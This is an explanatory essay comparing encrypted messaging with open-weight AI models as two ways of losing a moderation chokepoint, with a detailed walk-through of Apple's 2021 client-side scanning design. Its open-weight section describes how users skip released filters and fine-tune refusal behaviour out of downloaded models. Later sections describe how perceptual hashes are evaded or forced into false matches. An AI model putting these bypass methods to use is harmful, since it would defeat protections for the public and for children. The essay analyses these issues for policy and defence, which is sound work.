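# Preventing misuse without a chokepoint: end-to-end encrypted messaging and open-weight AI models

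## What an intermediary does, and what encryption and open weights take away

Content moderation means finding material that breaks a service's rules or the law, and acting on it. On most online services, the company that runs the service does this, because everything users send passes through its servers. The company is an intermediary, and its servers are a chokepoint, a point that all use must pass through and where one party can observe and stop it. Email providers filter spam there, and AI developers check there for requests for help with hacking or dangerous biology.

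End-to-end encryption and open-weight releases both remove the chokepoint. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, and the messaging company carries data it cannot read. An open-weight release lets anyone download the numbers that make up an AI model and run it on their own machine, so the developer never sees what they ask of it.

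End-to-end encryption and open weights both have large benefits. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of research on moderating encrypted services, that encryption protects journalists, officials and ordinary users against data breaches, malicious insiders and spying by the platform itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that open weights let people study and adapt models they could not afford to train, and keep sensitive data on their own computers. People who mean harm get the same privacy and freedom to adapt models. What could replace the chokepoint depends on what the intermediary did.

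### Moderation in four steps

An intermediary observes content, judges whether it breaks a rule, acts on that judgment, and later corrects its mistakes. Researchers divide this process differently. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists six phases, from defining the rules to educating users. Scheffler and Mayer list four parts: the problem, detection, response, and transparency towards users. Their "detection" covers both seeing a message and classifying it. Separating the two is useful because encryption stops the provider from seeing a message but does not make a readable message harder to classify.

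Suppose someone sends a photograph as a direct message on Instagram, which belongs to Meta. Instagram had offered optional end-to-end encryption since 2023, but Meta withdrew it on 8 May 2026 and can now potentially see the contents of all direct messages, according to MacRumors' *PSA* (2026). The photograph is still encrypted on its way to Meta's servers, as ordinary web traffic is, but the servers can decrypt it. To check the image, a service can compute a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly edits the image, and compare it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images collected by organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. If they match, the service can block the message, close the account and report the sender. If the match is wrong, the service can restore the account and remove the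 faulty fingerprint from the list, which corrects the check for all users' later messages.

A request goes through much the same process when it is sent to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and is reached through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests). Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, to write an exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Anthropic runs classifiers, automated checks that sort text into categories, on every request to the model. If they flag the request as offensive hacking, a less capable model may answer instead. The user sees a notice of the switch, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic can also warn users, suspend them or close their accounts (Anthropic, 2025). Hosted models and messaging platforms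 are similar in law too. Anthropic files its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) under the European Union's rules for online intermediaries, and the report describes proactive detection combined with reports from users.

None of this works without error. At launch, Anthropic's safeguards were tuned cautiously and sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. When Anthropic later redeployed the model with a new classifier, harmless requests set it off more often during routine coding. The company said it would keep refining the check, which it can do because every request still comes to its own servers. Appeals can also correct mistakes. No AI Lockout, a campaign on behalf of people who have lost their accounts, quotes Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025: 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals,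 or about 3.3% of the appeals. The low rate could mean that the bans were mostly sound or that the reviews were cursory.

A host can also withdraw a whole product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show what a closed release allows. Meta's Muse Image let people put other Instagram users into AI-generated pictures. Meta likewise removed the tool from Instagram in July 2026 after an outcry over privacy (Diaz, 2026, *Meta pulls the plug on Muse Image following Instagram uproar*).

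### What end-to-end encryption removes

Encryption uses a key, a secret number, to turn a readable message into data that looks random. Only someone with the right key can turn it back, so moderation depends on where the keys are stored. In an end-to-end encrypted service, they are stored only on the sender's and recipient's devices. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* explains that the sender's device encrypts the message before sending it, only the recipient has the keys to open it, and the keys change with every message.

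Scheffler and Mayer turn this into a definition with three properties:

- **Confidentiality.** Neither an attacker on the network nor the provider can tell the encrypted message from random data. This must hold even for an observer who can choose messages and see how they look once encrypted.
- **Integrity.** The recipient can tell if anyone has altered the message on the way.
- **Authentication.** Sender and recipient can confirm each other's identity with long-term secret keys.

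Confidentiality defeats the check on the photograph. If the sender uses WhatsApp instead of Instagram, Meta's server receives apparent noise. Two encryptions of the same picture have nothing visible in common, so the server can't match the picture against a list of known fingerprints. Integrity prevents the provider from quietly cutting an offending part from a message. The provider can still refuse to deliver a message or close the sender's account, but it has to decide without seeing the content.

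An encrypted messaging provider still has some information on which to base decisions. Green (2026) notes in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* that WhatsApp's encryption protects what people write but not necessarily the metadata, which shows who talks to whom, when, and how those contacts connect. The encryption guarantee also doesn't cover chats with businesses. Depending on the user's settings, Apple or Google, but not Meta, may also hold readable copies of messages in a cloud backup.

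Providers choose how much user data to hold, and the messaging app Signal has chosen to hold almost none. When it was subpoenaed in 2016, it could produce only the date and time a user registered and the date of the user's last connection, according to Signal's *Government Requests*. In March 2026, Signal reported, a grand jury in Washington seeking information on 37 phone numbers asked only for the accounts' creation and last connection times. Signal therefore has much less information than WhatsApp to use in finding abusive accounts.

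Every provider still controls its app. Encryption happens in software on the user's phone, and Meta writes WhatsApp's software without publishing the source code. Users therefore have to trust that it does what Meta says. Plaintiffs in a class action claim that it does not and that Meta can read nearly everyone's messages. The attorney general of Texas also disputes the encryption in a suit brought in May 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026). Green, a cryptographer who consulted for Facebook for about two weeks in 2016, found no solid evidence in the class action complaint. He argues that an app sending out messages or keys on that scale would almost certainly have traces of it in its code, and that outside experts can look for them in the compiled app. That is a good reason to doubt the allegation, but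 whoever supplies the app still decides what happens to a message before encryption and after decryption.

A provider can also drop encryption, as Meta did on Instagram. Meta said it did so because very few people had opted in. Sifaoui (2026) replied in *Built to fail* that low uptake was to be expected because the feature was off by default and available only in some regions. Whatever the motive, Meta's decision alone restored the chokepoint for all future messages on Instagram.

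### What publishing the weights removes

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A fairly short program runs a language model by converting the user's text into numbers and combining them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can do this without contacting the developer.

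Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access to models, from those that outsiders cannot use, through apps and APIs, to those whose weights, code and training data are all public. One level below open weights, some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The customer's data and later requests still pass through the developer's servers, which they no longer do when people download the weights and run the model themselves. Some developers restrict use through a licence, as Meta does with its Llama models, but a licence doesn't let the developer see what people do with their copies.

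A developer can publish its filters together with the model's weights, but each filter is a separate program. On a hosted service, the server passes each request through an input filter to the model, then passes the answer through an output filter, and the user can't change that order. Someone who has downloaded all the parts can send requests straight to the model and never start the filters. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable to release, since a business building a product on an open model may well want them, but trivial for a user to disable. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds limits on the number of requests, access controls, watermarks on AI output and monitoring to the measures that users bypass by running the model independently.

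Unlike a filter, a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is stored in its weights, so every copy includes it and skipping the filter doesn't remove it. But a user can remove it by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies, which gradually shifts the weights towards compliance. Casper and colleagues report that people have shared thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only aim to make removing them onerous.

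Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. OpenAI could roll back its update to GPT-4o, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can delete the files, which Bengio and colleagues think hinders many casual wrongdoers, but this doesn't remove copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and products that other companies have built on the old version inherit the flaw.

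### What each provider still controls

The table follows the photograph and the request for an exploit through the four steps once the chokepoint has gone.

| Step | Photograph sent with end-to-end encryption | Exploit request to a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Provider cannot see the image; it may see accounts and metadata | Developer sees nothing |
| Judge | Provider can judge behaviour, or content that a recipient chooses to report | Developer can judge only the model, before release |
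| Act | Provider can limit or close accounts and change the app | Developer cannot block the request or the user |
| Correct later | Provider can restore accounts and update the app | Developer can publish a new version; old copies keep working |

The messaging provider cannot see message content, but it has a continuing relationship with its users because their messages pass through its servers and it supplies new versions of the app. If a rule works badly, the provider can change it the next month. The developer of an open model may have no relationship with its users at all, since people can get their copy from somebody else.

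The developer has complete control over the model until the day of release. It chooses the training data and methods, and it can test the model, give outside auditors full access, or decide not to publish. Bengio and colleagues also describe staged release, in which a developer opens a model to progressively larger groups. The developer keeps the chokepoint, and can learn from how people use the model, as long as those groups use it on the developer's servers.

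A host can treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. For example, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. A developer that publishes weights cannot draw that distinction. It must decide in advance what to leave in the model or take out, and its choice applies equally to a hospital's security team and an extortionist.

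When the provider's servers can't check for misuse, the check can move to the user's device for messages, or to the weights for models. Client-side scanning checks content on the device itself, where a photograph is readable before encryption and again after decryption, and where the provider's own app is already running. The weights are the one part that nobody can remove from a working model. A developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of them from the start, for instance by data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training data. The developer can also try to make restoring the ability take more effort than most people will spend.

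## How scanning on the user's device works

Suppose the photograph's sender uses a messaging app with a client-side scanner built in. The scanner starts work after the sender chooses the picture and before the app encrypts it:

1. The scanner computes the picture's perceptual hash.
2. It compares the hash with a target list, the set of fingerprints or categories it has to look for.
3. A rule in the software sets the consequence of a match. The app may warn the sender, refuse to send the picture or prepare a report, and it may wait for several matches before doing anything.
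4. If the rule calls for a report, the app sends the provider some evidence, such as a copy of the picture, separately from the encrypted message.
5. An employee of the provider looks at the evidence and decides whether to close the account and inform the authorities.

The message is still end-to-end encrypted in transit. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers, argues that this encryption matters little once software has searched the message on someone else's behalf. The strength of this objection depends partly on who learns of a match, which varies greatly between designs.

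### Perceptual hashes

Programs often check whether two files are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from every bit of each file. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice construct two files that share one. Cryptographic hashes are therefore well suited to detecting tampering, but a list of them fails to catch a known abuse image once someone resizes it.

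A perceptual hash depends on what a picture looks like. One of the simplest kinds shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. A resized or recompressed copy keeps the same broad pattern of light and dark, so its 64 digits barely change. An unrelated picture with a similar pattern can produce the same digits, which is a false match. Making the hash more tolerant of editing therefore tends to produce more false matches.

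Hashes also solve a legal problem, since possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in many countries, even for a company that wants to block them. Abelson and colleagues explain that organisations that can legally hold the images supply companies with the hashes. These organisations are the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

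Apple's NeuralHash (2021) uses a neural network instead of a grid. Apple trained the network on pairs of pictures so that it gives similar numbers to altered copies of one picture and different numbers to different pictures. A further stage keeps a single bit for each measurement, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021), where CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a colour photograph and its black-and-white version, which have the same NeuralHash.

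Caudill (2021) contrasts Apple's hashing with Microsoft's older PhotoDNA, which gives an altered image a similar but not identical hash. Apple needed identical hashes because its encrypted comparison can test only whether two hashes are equal, not whether they are close. So an edit that changes even one bit of the hash prevents the system from detecting the image.

A match is a reason to look at a picture, but it does not prove what the picture contains. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) studied similar fingerprints as a way to trace where media came from. They concluded that fingerprints cannot give high-confidence results and are costly to use at scale, but help investigators who examine cases by hand.

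### Known images, new images and conversations

Finding copies of known images is the easiest task for a scanner. Someone at an organisation such as NCMEC has already judged the picture illegal, so the software only has to recognise it. A reviewer can usually settle a doubtful match at a glance. But hash matching cannot find pictures that nobody has reported yet, including newly taken ones.

To find new illegal images, a provider needs a classifier, which is a model trained on large sets of innocent and illegal pictures to estimate which group an unfamiliar picture belongs to. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that classifiers are the best way to filter video and usually the best way to filter text. Classifying is harder than matching because there is no confirmed case to compare a picture against. Nudity alone doesn't make a picture illegal, so the classifier has to distinguish a parent's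 bath-time photo from abuse, and a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

Grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse them, is even harder to detect because the evidence is often spread across several messages. A question such as "are you home alone?" may come from a parent or a predator. The software would have to analyze many messages together, estimate how old both people are and how they know each other, and interpret slang in every language people use on the service. A reviewer checking an alert would also have to read much of a private conversation.

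### Apple's 2021 design

Apple attempted only the easiest of these tasks. In August 2021 it announced a system to find known abuse images among the photos that people in the United States uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The system would not have scanned messages, or photos on a device with iCloud Photos switched off. Apple published the full protocol, so readers can follow a photo through every stage.

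Apple could not build the target list because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold the images. Apple (2021) therefore planned to take hashes from at least two child safety organisations under different governments and keep only those that appeared on both lists. This would have stopped a government from getting a political image onto phones by pressing one organisation to add it. Apple would have shipped the same list to every user worldwide inside the operating system. It would also have published a single fingerprint of the list, which users could compare with the fingerprint of the list on their own phone.

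The system had to hide Apple's list from users and the hashes of users' images from Apple. If the list on the phone had been readable, people could have tested their images against it and altered them until they passed. Apple could have used readable hashes from the phone to look for any picture it liked. Apple therefore used private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their collections share without revealing the rest.

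*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the protocol, which is built on elliptic curves. A computer can add points on such a curve and multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication. Apple picks a secret number α. For each hash x on the list, it converts x to a point H(x) and stores αH(x) in a table. It fills the empty cells with random points so that the phone cannot tell a listed hash from filler. The phone receives the table and the point L = αG, where G is a fixed public point.

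When the user uploads a photo with hash y, the phone looks up the point P in the cell where y would be if it were listed. (Each hash has two possible cells, and the phone tries both.) It then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γL

The phone derives a key from S and uses it to lock a small encrypted package, which Apple called a safety voucher. It uploads the voucher together with Q but keeps S to itself. Apple's server multiplies Q by α. If the photo is on the list, then P = αH(y), and so

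S = βαH(y) + γαG = αQ

The server has computed S without receiving it, and can open the outer layer of the voucher. If the photo is not on the list, αQ is unrelated to S and the server cannot open that layer. The phone cannot run this test because it does not have α. Bhowmick and colleagues insist that the phone not learn the result, since anyone who could see it could submit test images and work out what was on the list.

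Beneath the voucher's outer layer is a low-resolution copy of the picture, locked with a second key that is the same for all of an account's genuine vouchers. Each voucher holds one share of this key. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and 31 determine a curve of a higher degree. The phone hides the key in a curve of that higher degree and puts one point from the curve in each voucher as its share. With a threshold of 30, Apple needs more than 30 matching photos from one account to recover the key. Thirty or fewer shares contain no information about it.

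Apple could otherwise count the vouchers whose outer layer opens and learn, for instance, that someone has four matches. To prevent this, the phone replaces some real vouchers with dummies that open but contain only noise. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) gives the example of an account with 95 vouchers that open, 25 of them real matches and 70 dummies. Apple cannot tell which are which, and 25 shares are too few to recover the key. Once the real matches exceed the threshold, a decoding method can separate their shares from the noise.

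Apple could have unlocked the low-resolution copies only then, and only those of matching photos. Its server would have checked them against the known images with a different perceptual hash. Reviewers would have looked at any that matched again. If they saw abuse material, they would have disabled the account and reported the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could have appealed.

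The protocol protects honest users better than it catches dishonest ones. A modified phone could send false vouchers to hide its matches, and anyone could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos. The protocol also doesn't verify what the images behind the listed hashes show. Decentralized Thoughts notes that a dishonest server could hide a limited number of extra hashes in the table's spare cells. Bhowmick and colleagues left that problem to measures outside the cryptography, and Apple's answer was to let outside auditors check how it had built the list.

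### False matches and the threshold

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not abuse images and found three false matches with NCMEC's collection. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate as high as about 6 in a million for such pictures, at 95% confidence. For its planning, Apple assumed that one innocent photo in a million would match, about 33 times the rate in the larger test.

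If people send one billion pictures a day on a large service, one in 100,000 is a known abuse image, and the scanner catches all of those, it will produce 10,000 correct alerts a day. At the false-alert rate Apple measured, it would also flag about 30 innocent pictures a day. At the rate Apple assumed, it would flag 1,000, and about 9% of all alerts would be wrong. A classifier for new images that wrongly flags one innocent picture in a thousand would produce a million false alerts a day. Even if it also found 10,000 illegal pictures, 99% of its alerts would be wrong.

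Apple's threshold changes the result because the system counts matches per account. If an account holds N innocent photos and each has a probability p of matching, the expected number of false matches is λ = Np. If the errors are independent, the chance of k or more false matches is very nearly

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

A keen photographer might have 100,000 photos. At Apple's assumed rate of one false match per million photos, λ = 0.1. The table shows the chance of wrongly flagging this account and the expected number of false flags among 100 million accounts of the same size.

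| Matches needed for a flag | Chance for one innocent account | Expected false flags among 100 million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5 million |
| 2 | 0.47% | 470,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million | 8 |
| 31 | less than 1 in 10^64 | 0 |

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. Requiring eight matches would be enough for this photographer, but Apple set the threshold much higher because it assumed every library was larger than the largest one it stored. By the same formula, a threshold of 30 is enough for libraries of up to about six million photos.

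The formula produces tiny probabilities by multiplying small ones together, which is valid only if one false match does not make another more likely. In real photo libraries it does, because people take bursts of almost identical shots and NeuralHash is designed to give almost identical pictures the same hash. In the protocol of Bhowmick and colleagues, each photo has its own identifier and its own share of the key, so two photos with the same hash count as two matches. Suppose the photographer takes 31 shots of one sunset and they all get the same hash. Either all of them match or none do, so the chance that this one burst pushes the account over the threshold is one in a million, a million times the limit Apple promised.

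People can also cause false matches on purpose. In August 2021 a developer published a reconstruction of NeuralHash taken from an iPhone's software, and another user soon made two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that the reconstructed version was not the one it would use, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Someone who sent a victim dozens of such images would cause dozens of related false matches.

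The second hash and the human reviewers were meant to catch cases like these. If they worked, an Apple employee would have seen some of the wrongly flagged person's private photos, but no one would have reported that person. Apple had measured how often single images matched, not how often whole accounts would be flagged, so the one-in-a-trillion figure is best read as a calculation based on Apple's assumptions.

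### Why Apple withdrew it

Apple never deployed the system. It postponed the launch later in 2021, after protests and a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, and dropped the plan in December 2022. In a statement published by EFF, the digital rights group that delivered the petition, Apple said it could protect children without combing through personal data.

A fuller explanation came the following year. Gardner (2023), who heads the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, wrote to Apple's chief executive asking the company to return to its original plan. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that Apple had found no practical way to do it without endangering users' security and privacy. He gave three main reasons:

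- Scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves.
- A tool that searches for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others, such as political or religious material, and to search encrypted messages as well.
- Scanning systems on other platforms had wrongly caught parents who shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

The objection about parents is the weakest one against Apple's own design. A parent's new photo of a baby would not be on any list of known images, so it could match only by accident, and more than 30 photos would have to match before anyone saw them. The objection is stronger against classifiers. The worry that the system could be used to search for other content is harder to answer, because the cryptography works the same way whatever images the hashes come from. In 2021 Apple said it would refuse any request to add other material.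 Two years later Neuenschwander asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool.

Some commentators guessed that Apple proposed the system partly in response to officials who opposed plans to encrypt iCloud end to end (Monteiro, 2026, *Security Is Not Enough*). If they were right, that would explain why Apple designed such an elaborate way to check photos without reading them.

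The dispute continued after the withdrawal. Gardner held a fifth protest at Apple's headquarters in June 2026, according to The News International's *Apple's iOS 27 child safety overhaul* (2026). In July, a judge dismissed a lawsuit over abuse material on iCloud and said protecting children was a matter for lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). Douglas's *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (2026) reports that West Virginia's separate case continues in that state's courts.

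### Warnings that stay on the device

Apple announced another scanner, Communication Safety, in August 2021, and kept this one. It uses a classifier on a child's device to look for nudity in pictures that the child receives or is about to send. It needs no target list because it looks for a kind of picture rather than particular ones. If it detects nudity, it blurs the picture, offers help, and asks whether the child wants to continue.

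In the version Apple first described, parents had to switch the feature on. They could also choose to be notified if a child under 13 went ahead after two warnings. The notification did not include the picture, and the child knew about it in advance. Nothing went to Apple or the police, not even the fact that a warning had appeared.

Apple has since expanded the feature beyond its Messages app. By August 2023 it was on by default for all child accounts and covered video, and other companies could build it into their own apps. Adults could turn on a similar warning for themselves. *Explaining Communication Safety* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple extended the feature to violent imagery with iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's software. The British government now plans to require Apple and Google to block nude images on children's devices, according to *Apple faces new UK rules over nude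 images on children's iPhones* (Mendes, 2026).

Because nothing leaves the device, mistakes do far less harm. If the classifier wrongly flags a beach photo, the child sees a blurred picture and a needless warning, and can tap to view it. Under the original rules, a parent of a younger child might also have received a mistaken notification, but could have checked the picture on the child's phone. An error rate of one in a thousand would be far too high for a system that reports people to the police, but here it would mean one unnecessary warning per thousand innocent pictures. Apple could therefore use a classifier here and attempt the harder task of recognising new images.

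The two designs restore different parts of moderation. Apple's iCloud system would have let the company see matching photos only in accounts that passed the threshold of 30 matches. Child safety organisations would have judged the images when compiling the list, and Apple's reviewers would have judged the matching photos. Apple could then have closed the account, and restored it if an appeal succeeded. But it could not have stopped the first 30 matching photos, because neither the phone nor the server could have identified them as matches until the account passed the threshold.

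With Communication Safety, software on the device checks pictures for nudity, and the child decides what to do after a warning. Apple can improve the classifier in a later update, but it receives no record of wrong warnings to learn from. It also can't act against the person at the other end. An adult who sends a nude picture to a child keeps the account and can try another child, unless someone who has seen the picture reports it.

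## The case for and against scanning on the device

### What supporters want scanning to do

A warning on a child's phone does not stop adults who trade pictures of abuse. Supporters of client-side scanning want providers to find such people even on encrypted services. Levy and Robinson (2022) make the most detailed argument for scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. Ian Levy was then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They wrote that the paper did not represent government policy.

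Levy and Robinson start with the number of reports NCMEC received in 2021, which was 29.4 million, most of them from technology companies. They warn that this figure means little by itself, because many reports concern people who pass on a shocking picture in disgust or as a bad joke. Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC that year and sent 20,038 of them, about one in five, to local police forces. In the same year British police arrested or questioned more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences and protected more than 8,700 children. The figures show that reports reach the police in useful numbers, but Levy and Robinson could not work out how many of the police cases depended on a company's report, which may start an investigation or only add evidence to one.

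Levy and Robinson doubt that metadata can replace picture matching on a provider's servers, which end-to-end encryption prevents. Police need strong grounds to arrest people or put them under surveillance. A confirmed illegal picture is enough, but a company's statement that its software flagged someone as suspicious is unlikely to be.

Britain's Internet Watch Foundation argues that matching photos against a list of known abuse images works and preserves privacy. One reason to think so is that, under Apple's 2021 design, the company would have learned nothing about photos that didn't match the list. Supporters also point to the privacy of victims, because strangers continue to look at their abuse for years. In 2021, ECPAT, a child protection network, surveyed 9,410 adults in eight European countries, and more than 75% considered detecting abuse at least as important as their own privacy.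 People who support detection in general may still object to a scanner on their own phone.

Levy and Robinson also think the debate has focused too much on offenders who swap known images. They describe seven kinds of harm, from teenagers who willingly exchange nude pictures to adults who pay to watch live abuse, and would treat each differently. To counter grooming, for example, they suggest a language model that runs entirely on the child's phone. If a conversation seems to be turning dangerous, the phone warns the child and suggests reporting it, and a moderator sees the messages only if the child agrees. They conclude that providers could scan safely in many situations.

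Abelson and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion nine months earlier. They found no design that would substantially help the police without unduly endangering the privacy and security of law-abiding people.

### People who try to avoid detection

The first objection is that scanning will fail against the people it is meant to catch. Researchers have shown for many perceptual hashes that someone can alter a picture so that it looks the same but its hash no longer matches. Abelson and colleagues add that moving the scanner onto phones makes evasion easier, because people can study software on their own device more closely than software on a company's server.

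Levy and Robinson reply that it depends on whose phone the scanner is on. A child being groomed has no reason to disable a warning, and someone who forwards a picture in disgust has no reason to disguise it. Offenders who trade pictures with each other do have a reason to evade the scanner, and Levy and Robinson expect some to use modified apps, which providers can try to detect with varying success. Scanning would therefore mostly catch careless offenders. It is hard to tell from past reports how many offenders are careless, because the reports cover only people the scanners caught.

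Better hashes could make evasion harder. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, describe a defence called DualShield, which strengthens an existing perceptual hash without retraining it. It has two parts:

- **Hardening before publication.** The owner of a picture makes small changes to it before publishing it. An algorithm chooses the changes so that later copies will match the original more reliably and unrelated pictures still won't.
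- **Smoothing during matching.** The matcher adds random noise to both pictures and compares them, repeats this many times, and goes with the majority. A change that would flip a single comparison is less likely to flip most of them.

Smoothing also provides a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the matcher is statistically confident that at least a share p of the noisy comparisons would agree that two pictures match. Then no change to the uploaded picture smaller than

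R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can turn the match into a non-match. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If p is 84%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and the guarantee covers changes up to size σ. If p is only 50%, it covers nothing.

Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes, including NeuralHash, on three collections of pictures. The table gives the share of attempts that avoided detection, averaged over all eight hashes and three sizes of change.

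| Defence | Attacker knows the hash and the defence | Attacker cannot see inside the hash | Average guaranteed radius R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% | None for most hashes |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

With both parts in place, well-informed attackers succeeded 0.09% of the time with the smallest changes tested and 30.8% of the time with the largest, which visibly damaged the pictures. In practice, the hashes often withstood changes much larger than the guarantee covers.

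One of the eight hashes makes the full defence's 11.8% average look better than it should. In this test, that hash matched every pair of unrelated pictures, with or without DualShield, so it is useless for picking out abuse images. But no disguised copy got past it once DualShield was in place, and that result counts towards the average. Without this hash, the average rises to 13.5%. DualShield made another hash worse at recognising pictures after ordinary edits such as cropping and rotation, raising its miss rate from 0.5% to 23.6%.

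For abuse images, the relevant row of the table is the middle one, smoothing alone. Hardening requires a picture's owner to cooperate and treat it before anyone else has a copy, and the pictures on NCMEC's list are already in circulation. With smoothing alone, well-informed attackers still succeeded in more than two out of five attempts. Sun and colleagues also assume that the defender runs the matcher and chooses the noise, as a company can on its own server, but on a phone the person trying to avoid detection controls the device.

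Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, replace the perceptual hash with a different kind of hash. It can test whether the pixel values of two pictures differ by less than a set limit, with almost no chance of missing a pair that do. To avoid a match, someone would have to change the picture by more than the limit, which can spoil the picture if the limit is high enough. But the method is slow. They split a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 blocks, and one comparison took 0.0128 seconds per block with a limit of 1% and 0.2641 seconds with a limit of 14%. Comparing the blocks one after another would take about 13 seconds at the lower limit and over four minutes at the higher one. A computer can process many blocks at once, but a scanner also has to check each picture against a long list. The method also compares pixels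 position by position, so cropping or rotating a picture can take it past the limit without spoiling it.

### Innocent pictures made to match

Someone could also send a victim harmless-looking pictures that set off the scanner. Abelson and colleagues fear that a government could get dissidents reported this way, or that offenders could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Scanners on servers have the same weakness, but a scanner on a phone gives attackers a copy to test their pictures on.

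Levy and Robinson reply that a moderator at the company usually looks at the picture first, then NCMEC, then the national police agency, so critics are wrong to assume that an alert goes straight to the police. A few companies skip the moderator's check. Reviewers would dismiss an obviously innocent picture, such as one of a cat, even if its hash triggered an alert. The reply is less convincing for pictures that only an expert can judge.

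Human review doesn't protect someone who is sent a real abuse image. According to Abelson and colleagues, people already harass journalists by sending them such images and then reporting the journalists. Automatic reports could make the second step unnecessary. Reviewers would correctly confirm that the image is illegal, and the police would have to find out how the recipient got it. This can happen on any service that scans its users' pictures, with or without encryption.

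Reviewers can also check only a limited number of pictures. Facebook already employed 15,000 moderators when Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2021, and false alerts from a classifier would add to their work. The scanner would also wrongly flag some groups more than others. Europol, the EU's police agency, searched texts for about 5,000 words and slang terms connected with drugs and guns, in several languages. A phone that did the same would flag many hunters and crime writers. If the developers had too few ordinary Albanian messages to test the scanner on, it might flag Albanian speakers more often than others.

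### Who controls the target list

The target list has to stay secret, so users can't tell whether someone has added a picture of a protest to it. Apple planned to require agreement between organisations under two governments, but Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would have done if Russia and Belarus had submitted the same hashes. They also note that Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and removed a Russian opposition group's voting app from its store.

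Levy and Robinson know of no law that an oppressive government could use to force NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation to add a picture to their databases. But a government can also press the company that makes the phone, which may have employees and customers in that government's country. Levy and Robinson do take the danger of tampering seriously, because they think it sensible to assume that at least one person who manages these databases is sexually attracted to children. Such a person might remove pictures as well as add them.

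Levy and Robinson propose that child protection organisations agree on a single list of images. A program computes a cryptographic hash of every image, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash remains, which the organisations publish. Changing any image changes this final hash, so two organisations with the same final hash have the same list. The scanner would work only with a list that matches the published hash, and independent auditors would look at the images themselves. The law does not yet allow such an audit, but Levy and Robinson think governments could overcome this obstacle fairly easily.

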